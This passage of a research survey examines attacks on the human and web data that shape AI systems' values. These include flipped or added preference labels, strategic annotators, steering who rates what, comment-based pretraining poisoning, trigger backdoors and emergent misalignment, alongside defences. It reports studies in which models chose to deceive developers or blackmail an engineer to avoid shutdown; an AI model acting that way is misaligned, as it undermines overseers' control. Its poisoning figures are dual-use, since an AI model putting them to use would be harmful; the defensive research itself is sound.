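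Checking that each participant is a different person also reduces privacy. Huang and colleagues collected no names and avoided analysing the results by demographic group, partly to protect participants. Some people will criticise an employer or a government only if nobody can trace the criticism to them. An outside company can reduce the problem by doing the check without passing on names, although participants then have to trust that company.

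Filtering proposals by source can also discard good ones along with bad ones. The public constitution includes a focus on making responses accessible and flexible for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution lacked. The public model showed an especially large reduction in disability bias, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this focus may explain it. Anthropic would have missed the idea if it had accepted principles only from recognised experts or established documents.

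Records of how a principle developed take fewer resources to produce and don't reveal anyone's identity. Huang and colleagues published a table that links merged principles to the submitted statements behind them, so outsiders can check whether the organisers changed the meaning. Even a careful record can contain errors. In this table, the row for the principle on accepting different kinds of people lists two statements about asking users for clarification, so readers cannot trace that principle to its sources.

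A designer could let anyone propose principles anonymously but allow only a verified random sample to vote on them. An unknown source could then add a candidate principle without giving it any weight. An attacker could still flood the voters with proposals. If 10,000 extra statements had got past the moderators, the 38,252 votes would have averaged fewer than four per statement, too few to tell a popular principle from an unpopular one. Limiting each person to a few proposals would prevent this, but the designer would have to check proposers' identities to enforce the limit.

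## Human judgments falsified, or steered by who is asked

Even when participants' identities are verified, they may answer dishonestly, or the organisers may put a question to an unfair selection of them. An attacker can therefore alter the human judgments that determine how much credence each value hypothesis gets, without changing the system's list of hypotheses. This can take far less effort than copying a hypothesis. In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 3.5 billion copies of a hypothesis to cancel out ten honest judgments against it. Reversing five of those judgments, or adding ten false ones in its favour, would have the same effect.

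### Flipped labels and added comparisons

Most research on false judgments concerns the comparisons that developers use to train language models. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) carefully selected and reversed 5 percent of the labels in a dataset where people had compared answers for harmlessness. They wanted the trained model to write longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by length. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.10 percent of prompts, compared with 57.09 percent when the researchers chose labels at random from the comparisons that a shorter answer had won. Careful selection also made the attack harder to notice, because it raised the share of harmful answers from 7.41 to 9.90 percent, while random selection raised it to 13.65 percent.

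In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons, instead of reversing existing ones, to make a model praise or criticise one of six subjects, including Coca Cola and refugees. They added 3,500 comparisons to one public dataset and 2,000 to another, equal to 1 percent and 4.6 percent of the originals. By their criteria, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks meant to produce praise, the model praised the subject in at least 95 percent of its top-ranked answers, even when the question was unrelated to the subject.

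The poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the attack. A reward model trained on clean data rarely chose the planted answers unless they already made up most of the language model's output. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest using separate data sources for the reward model and the language model.

Some attacks need even fewer labels. Wu and co-authors succeeded by flipping only 0.3 percent, according to *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In their own experiment, Shi and colleagues examined the internals of a reward model to find the comparisons that most strongly taught it to prefer safe answers. Flipping a small number of these sharply lowered the model's safety score but barely affected its score for general chat.

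### How many labels an attacker has to flip

These experiments show that particular attacks work, but they don't establish the minimum number of false labels an attack needs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, a theoretical paper from 2025, analysed attackers who add comparisons and left flipped labels to future work. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied flipped labels in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their attacker knows the whole dataset and how the learner represents answers, and wants training to produce a particular model. The attacker can flip labels but cannot add comparisons or edit answers.

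Yang and colleagues study a simplified learner that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Each comparison pushes the weights in some direction, and training stops where all the pushes cancel out. Reversing a label changes that comparison's push by a fixed vector v_i, whatever the current weights are. To make training stop at the target model, the attacker needs a set F of comparisons for which

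Σ_{i in F} v_i = −g

where g is the total push that the honest data would exert at the target. No v_i is longer than 2β, where β is a training setting, so the attacker needs at least |g|/(2β) flips. Since g adds up the pushes from every comparison, it will usually grow with the dataset. An attacker with a given target would then need a certain share of the labels rather than a fixed number.

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Yang and colleagues also prove that no attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

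|g|² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

where B is the length of the longest v_i. The number μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two most similar vectors line up. With B = 1 and K = 16, the formula rules out an attack if g is longer than 4 when μ is 0, longer than 8 when μ is 0.2, and longer than 16 when μ is 1. A single pair of near-duplicate comparisons is enough to bring μ close to 1, so a large real dataset would probably get only the weakest guarantee.

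The experiments used comparisons taken from Reddit votes. In one, the researchers secretly chose 7 of 50 labels to flip, worked out which model those flips would produce, and gave that model to two attack algorithms as the target. Both algorithms found those seven labels, the faster one in about 0.14 milliseconds. The model trained on the flipped data was about 19 times as far from the model trained on the original labels as from the target. Because the researchers built a working attack into the data, the test shows how quickly an attacker can find one that exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary data allow one. The attack also flipped 14 percent of the labels, a much larger share than the earlier attacks needed.

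A defence followed in October 2026. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, score each comparison by how much a reversed label would change training, and remove the K comparisons with the highest scores. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. The score is the same whether or not somebody has flipped the label, so the defender doesn't have to know which labels are false. If the attacker flips at most K of N labels, the push on the weights differs from that of honest training by at most

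(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

where S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the next highest. The first part limits the distortion that removing data can cause without any attack, and the second limits the effect of the false labels that remain.

Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, K is 50, and the 50 highest scores are 1 and the rest are 0.1. The two parts are then 0.055 and 0.005. With no defence, 50 flips could change the push by at most S/N, which is 0.05. The formula always includes S/N, so its guarantee is never better than having no defence. In practice the defence can still help, because removing comparisons does little harm if they mostly agree with the ones that stay. In the experiments, removal worked best when the attacker had concentrated on high-scoring comparisons. But those comparisons are between very different answers, and may reveal the most about what people value.

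### Why an annotator gains by exaggerating

False judgments can also come from ordinary annotators who want the model to suit them. Under the Bradley-Terry model used in reward learning, someone who prefers one answer by 0.41 points should choose it about 60 percent of the time. If they choose it 95 percent of the time, they appear to prefer it by 2.94 points, about seven times as much.

When a system averages people's preferences, an annotator can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose three annotators value humour in answers at −1, −1 and +1. The average is −0.33, so the model avoids jokes. If the third annotator claims a value of +3, the average becomes +0.33 and the model adds them. The median would stay at −1 whatever the third annotator claimed.

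Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one strategic annotator can undermine an existing method that maximises average welfare. In the worst case, the annotator can reduce the result from nearly the best possible to nearly zero by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

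A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k annotators, every strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, even with unlimited data. With 100 annotators, that is 1 percent. The proof relies on a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one annotator gives a very bad result if the other 99 want the opposite. Such cases are extreme, and the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues doesn't imply that they are common.

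The paper's own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and plans cautiously around the remaining uncertainty. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. This guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others, which may be unrealistic for text, where, for instance, being more humorous often means being less brief.

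The loss of average welfare is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. (This leaves out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best behaviour.) Hiring ten times as many annotators cuts the first term by about two thirds but multiplies the second by ten. To keep the second term constant, each annotator would have to make 100 times as many comparisons.

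Taking medians also leaves the system open to false identities. An attacker with six accounts controls every median when there are only five honest annotators, so the developer still needs identity checks. Medians give no extra weight to a minority with much more at stake, such as the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a case in which ordinary training removes the incentive to exaggerate. If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, their choices don't show how strong it is, so nobody can exaggerate by choosing an answer more often. On average, training on the pooled comparisons has the same effect as picking one annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. A lie would matter only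 when the liar was picked, and the model would then follow a choice the liar didn't want.

The result is exact only in the limit where each annotator's choices are perfectly consistent. It also assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features, that users ask the same mix of questions the annotators saw, and that the model chooses answers with the probabilities it has learned rather than always giving the higher-scoring one.

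Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following random annotators can also produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare when most people mildly prefer one answer and a few strongly need the other. They find no conflict this extreme in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the welfare loss was limited.

A strategyproof method gives people no reason to lie, but someone who sincerely wants a harmful model can push for one by answering honestly. Even if everyone is honest and well-meaning, the result for each question depends on which annotators answer it, so whoever assigns the questions can influence the model.

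### Honest judgments from chosen panels

In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested how far that influence goes. In their setup, an organisation wants a model that reflects its community's judgments, but each member has time to judge only a few items. A collector assigns the items, using members' past judgments to predict their answers. Everyone answers truthfully, and the collector cannot change how many items each person judges or how many people judge each item. If the organisation requires a certain demographic mix of judges for each item, the collector must meet that requirement too.

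Suppose Alice has a 0.8 chance of calling a chatbot's health answer unsafe and a 0.3 chance of calling its political answer unsafe. Bob's chances are 0.4 and 0.6. If Alice judges the political answer and Bob the health answer, the expected number of unsafe verdicts is 0.7. If they swap, it is 1.4. Whoever collects the judgments can therefore change the expected number by choosing who judges which answer. This works because the difference in strictness between Alice and Bob depends on the topic. If Alice were stricter than Bob by the same amount on both topics, the swap would make no difference, because each of them judges one answer either way.

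Such a collector can even reverse a majority. One of the theorems implies that 27 people could rank three options so that majorities of 15 to 12 prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Each person compares one pair of options, and nine people compare each pair. By choosing who compares which pair, the collector can produce a 6 to 3 majority for B over A, or reverse all three results. The theorem shows only that such a group is possible, and the collector has to know everyone's ranking.

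The experiments used real judgments from existing datasets and simulated the assignments. In the first set, people had judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. For each simulated assignment, the researchers trained a small language model on the resulting judgments and counted how many new replies it flagged as unsafe. The table compares assignments designed to raise that number with the average of six assignments made without looking at any judgments.

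| Dataset and split | People | Judgments used | Change in unsafe flags, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 conversations, first split | 104 | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 350 conversations, second split | 104 | 312 | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| 990 conversations, smaller training set | 144 | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 990 conversations, larger training set | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

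The 63-point rise is much larger than the other three estimates, which lie between 5 and 9 points. The interval for the larger training set includes zero. With a different language model, the rises in the first two splits were 37.0 and 2.4 points.

The result for the larger training set also depends on which assignments are used for comparison. The steered model flagged 5.5 points fewer replies than models trained on the first two assignments that Liu and colleagues had made without using judgments, although the interval for this difference also includes zero. In this split, models trained on different assignments made without using judgments disagreed on 13 percent of decisions on average. The choice of who judges which replies can therefore matter a good deal even when nobody is trying to steer the outcome.

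A second dataset, containing 48 people's ratings of how hazardous short road videos looked, gave clearer results. In the simulation, each person rated 18 of 288 training videos, and three people rated each video. Assigning raters to videos so as to raise the trained model's ratings raised them by 3.58 points on a 100-point scale, and assigning them so as to lower the ratings lowered them by 3.46. The share of videos that the model rated above 50 rose by 12.5 percentage points in the first case and fell by 9.5 in the second.

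Control experiments confirmed that the collector relied on knowing individuals' views on particular subjects. With people's real histories, the models steered up and down differed by 7.04 points. When the researchers kept each person's past deviations from the predicted ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to, the gap fell to about zero (−0.23). Giving the collector someone else's history for each person also made steering much less effective.

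More detailed records gave the collector more power. The gap was 2.31 points when the collector could link 16 past ratings to each person, 4.91 with 64 and 7.04 with all 288. But provenance checks need records of who gave which judgment. An organisation could keep those records for auditors and withhold them from whoever assigns the tasks.

Another possible safeguard is to give the collector less choice over who rates what. Liu and colleagues fixed half of the assignments by a public rule that ignored people's judgments and let the collector fill in the rest. The gap between the two steered models fell from 7.04 to 2.76 points, with no loss of ratings. For another type of image model, it fell from 9.00 to 3.47. Requiring each person to rate a set number of videos from each group of similar videos narrowed the gap to 4.99 points, compared with 6.54 when the groups mixed unrelated videos. A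 similar rule for the chatbot replies had no clear benefit.

Shifting all the model's scores afterwards so that their average matched a separate set of ratings still left a noticeable effect on the flags. When the researchers also rescaled the scores, they could no longer detect a clear effect. Both corrections require ratings that the collector did not assign.

These experiments demonstrate a vulnerability using real human judgments, but Liu and colleagues do not report that anyone has exploited it. The attacker needs more access than someone who submits comparisons from outside, but a contractor that schedules the work for a developer would have enough.

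### When a filter changes the verdict

A developer who suspects false or careless judgments might remove the annotators who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, show that removing them changes more than the amount of noise. In two public datasets, they compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar material. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 19.9 percent of pairs in the first dataset and 35.7 percent in the second. One person rated a chatbot's friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

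In the second dataset, annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore made the data stricter and reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests. Suppose two consistent annotators rate a request 60 and 65, three inconsistent annotators rate it 30, 40 and 45, and any rating above 50 counts as harmful. The majority calls the request harmless, but if the inconsistent annotators are removed, both remaining annotators call it harmful.

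The stricter verdicts may be better, since people who read carefully may notice more dangers. But Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a trained model. People can also use a filter to change values on purpose. Shi and colleagues discarded the comparisons that did least to teach safety, and the reward model's safety score improved. They ranked the comparisons by the same measure they had used to choose which labels to flip in their attack.

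Inconsistency can also be a sign of real moral uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the first dataset where someone had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They judged that 57 percent involved material on which people had no real preference, such as greetings. In another 32 percent, people seemed to weigh different considerations each time. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. Such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. If a developer removes inconsistent annotators, a system that learns its credences from the remaining judgments will be more certain than the public is.

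A consistency filter would probably not catch a deliberate attacker either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that these checks miss annotators who apply an unusual interpretation consistently. They would also miss someone who always gives the same false verdict. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators are attackers of this kind, and the filter removes 40 honest annotators who answered inconsistently. The attackers' share of the judgments then rises from 10 percent to almost 17 percent.

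## Web comments that end up in training data

Before annotators judge its answers, a language model is pretrained to predict text, most of it from the public web. Nobody recruits or checks the people who wrote that text, and anyone can add to it by posting a comment under an article. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such a comment would reach a training dataset. The attacker in the study can post on public websites but cannot see the developer's data and does not know which pages the developer will collect. The researchers simulated the process without posting on any live site, so their results show a vulnerability rather than an actual attack.

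### From a comment to a dataset

A comment gets into the data only if the page accepts comments, the text survives conversion from a web page to plain text, and the page passes the developer's filters. The overall probability is therefore a product:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text captured) × P(page passes filters)

Graf and colleagues estimated the three parts using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open training datasets. They found comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages. They replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and 71.9 percent of the replacements survived conversion to text.

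The filters came from Dolma 3, an open dataset. Rules on length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8 percent of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 percent of the remainder, so 5.5 percent of the pages passed all three. Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.13 percent.

Wikipedia, which earlier work on poisoning had targeted, makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. A campaign that reached every comment section could affect about twice as many documents. But this comparison probably overstates the attacker's reach. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 let people post without an account. If attackers could use only those pages, the share of documents they could affect would fall to about 0.03 percent, less than half of Wikipedia's share.

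A comment is also only a small part of a page. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens. If each page has 1,000 tokens, one such comment on 0.13 percent of pages would make up 0.0065 percent of the text.

Removing duplicate documents did not affect how many comments survived, because this kind of filter compares whole pages, and a recipe and a football report are still different pages when the same comment appears under both. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 65.3 percent of claims that one company was better than another survived, compared with 1.2 percent of the passages of random characters.

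The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route into the data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archive, because the archive stores pages without running the scripts that fill those slots.

### What the comments did to trained models

To find out whether such text changes a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on web text mixed with short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The exchanges made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens. Using 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies, they then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

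Models trained without the planted text favoured the promoted company 52 to 55 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate before and after instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow requests.

| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
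| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning, which used no planted text, removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. At the highest rate, about 40 percent of the shift remained in the smallest model and less than 15 percent in the two largest.

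Before tuning, the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001 percent, affected large models more than small ones, perhaps because the large models saw more of the planted text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the planted text came to 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At 50 tokens per comment, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments that made it through every filter. If each comment had a 0.13 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who chose pages at random would have to post nearly 8 million comments to produce a shift of 2.3 points after tuning.

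### Why a backdoor is not a change of values

The October 2025 experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* had a much greater effect with a similar amount of planted text. In them, 250 documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

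These documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared but write normally otherwise. In a related experiment on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, a model learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and continued to refuse other harmful requests.

If a model's values are the way it ranks actions across situations, a backdoor changes that ranking only in situations that contain the trigger. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. A change in general values would also affect choices in situations that the planted documents never mention.

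The trigger probably also explains why so few documents are enough. No clean document contains it, so nothing else in the data contradicts the planted rule. A claim about what is good, however, competes with everything else the training text implies about how to behave. Rewriting also hinders backdoors, since only 6.7 percent of the trigger phrases in Graf and colleagues' test survived it.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied false statements that compete with true ones in the training data. They continued the pretraining of models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts, replacing some of the statements with plausible falsehoods, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time when 10 percent of the statements were false, 27 to 33 percent of the time when half were, and over 55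 percent of the time when 90 percent or more were. The number of false statements rose along with their share, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

Scores on alignment tests stayed largely the same, so the training changed particular beliefs without much effect on general conduct. A system with good values can still act badly if its beliefs are false. Graf and colleagues' planted text also changed which company a model favoured, but they did not test whether it changed what the model treated as right or wrong.

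### Documents about how AI systems behave

Documents can affect a model's conduct more broadly when they describe AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They gave two of the models synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. This text made up about 1 percent of the training data. They removed most discussion of AI from another model's training data.

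They then asked each model questions that offered a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not those in a second set.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
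| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents changed the models' choices far beyond the situations they described, while the bad ones had a small effect that did not carry over to the second set of questions. The effect of the good documents also persisted after further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model given bad documents also ended up less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text.

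This result is only partly reassuring, because Tice and colleagues also found that bad documents could have a lasting effect if they appeared late in training. But even their smallest addition, made at the very end of training, was about 500 million tokens, or 10 million comments of 50 tokens each. The tests were also simple choices between two written options, which may not predict how a more capable model acts.

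Anthropic deliberately uses documents this way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe tests in which a Claude model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing a fictional engineer. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, improvements from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

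Kutasov and colleagues also found that reasons mattered more than examples of good conduct. On three tests of this kind, training on conversations in which the model passed up a chance to misbehave reduced the misalignment rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the conversations also discussed ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They got a similar improvement with a much smaller dataset in which the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own.

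These experiments show how documents can affect a model trained on them, but Anthropic controlled the training data, so they don't show that an outsider could get enough documents into it.

Narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects with much less data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained a model on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and the political views it expressed on subjects far from economics also shifted. A reviewer looking for political propaganda could easily miss such a dataset.

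In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code in the training examples as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

### A model as a mixture of personas

One explanation for these results is that a model has learned to imitate many characters, or personas, and that training changes how much weight each one gets. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data, and later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Insecure code that nobody asked for is evidence that the Assistant is careless or malicious,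 so training on it makes other careless or malicious behaviour more likely.

In its strictest form, this is Bayesian updating. If persona i has weight w_i and would give answer y to prompt x with probability p_i(y|x), the model as a whole gives it with probability

p(y|x) = Σ w_i p_i(y|x)

Training on an answer changes the weights of a model's personas the way evidence changes credences in value hypotheses, so planted documents act as false evidence for one of the personas. Suppose a reckless persona has a weight of 0.01, a careful one has 0.99, and the reckless one is four times as likely to give a piece of bad medical advice. Training on five such examples would raise the reckless persona's weight to 0.91. Five copies of a single document would have the same effect, because each copy would count as new evidence.

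*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code produced misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48. These rates are lower than one might expect from so much evidence for a malicious persona. A mixture of personas can account for them if most characters who write insecure code behave normally elsewhere, because code alone would not distinguish those characters from the malicious ones. But this explanation makes the theory harder to test, since almost any rate would fit some set of personas.

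Stronger evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which found a pattern of internal activity in an OpenAI model that largely controls whether the model becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues point out that the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on a character the model had already learned.

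Nadaf tested the idea by intervening on a model of 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, Nadaf identified the internal directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Harmful fine-tuning then made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned. Blocking those directions throughout the fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

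These results come from one model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they don't show that the persona came from pretraining. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data. When Nadaf compared insecure code with the version framed as course material, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 percent, the opposite of what the mixture predicts.

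Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that models play assigned characters less well after harmful training, which suggests that the training damages the characters themselves as well as changing which one dominates. They had models from four families answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent, but general knowledge did not clearly decline.

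The amount of change does not depend on the data alone either. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. The two rates followed nearly the same curve across models and most training settings, which fits the idea of a shared persona. The curve is a straight line after a standard transformation:

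Φ⁻¹(rate on other subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution. But β depended on which part of the network they trained. For training on medical advice and testing on home repairs, it was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three.

Suppose unsafe medical answers rise from 16 to 84 percent, and unsafe answers about home repairs start at 2.3 percent. The home-repair rate then reaches 23 percent with a β of 0.63 and about 10 percent with a β of 0.37. The same data can spread a trait widely or keep it fairly contained, depending on a technical choice by the developer. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

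A trait may also appear only in settings that resemble the training data. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven experimental setups and warns that researchers can mistake such conditional behaviour for a general change, or overlook a general change that depends on a cue missing from the test. A planted value that appears only when certain cues are present is closer to a backdoor than to a general change in values.

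Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict Bayesian version "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. The mixture predicts reasonably well which way a text will push a model, but not how far. It also doesn't provide a list of weights to cap, so a developer who wanted to limit the influence of a planted persona would have to work on the data or on later training.

### Checking documents and retraining models

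Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could strip comments from web pages or filter them separately. They could also give less weight to pages where strangers can post without an account, and flag comments added between crawls. Developers would need to know only which part of a page the text came from, so these checks avoid the loss of privacy that comes with verifying identities. Developers would lose the most content on forums, where users' posts are the main content. Website owners could also help by requiring accounts to comment, which would protect a large part of the web if done on sites that use WordPress, a publishing system that appears on 85.2 percent of the pages with comments.

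Knowing the source of a document does not help when people wrote the harmful text sincerely. Nobody planted the ordinary discussion of AI in Tice and colleagues' training data, yet removing it lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent. Adding good documents worked better than removing harmful ones, and the developer can vouch for the source of the documents it adds.

Near-duplicate removal would have to compare passages instead of whole pages to catch a comment pasted under thousands of articles. Such a filter could probably have removed most of the planted text in Graf and colleagues' training experiment, which drew on only 40 exchanges for each pair of companies. An attacker would respond by varying the wording, and the rewriting test suggests that a claim usually survives rephrasing. Similarity weights could compare meaning instead of wording, but they would also discount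 independent agreement.

Filtering may fail even when a developer knows how an attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They recommend auditing the model after training as well, though an audit can miss a backdoor if none of its tests includes the trigger.

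Later training has worked better. It removed most of the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues realigned an emergently misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. But further training on clean text weakened a planted backdoor only gradually, and by an amount that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data.

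The documents a model is trained on can also affect what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models given different documents could end up with different values after identical alignment training. If an attacker's documents reached that intermediate stage, their effect might therefore not need to survive alignment training unchanged, as long as they changed what the model learned from it.
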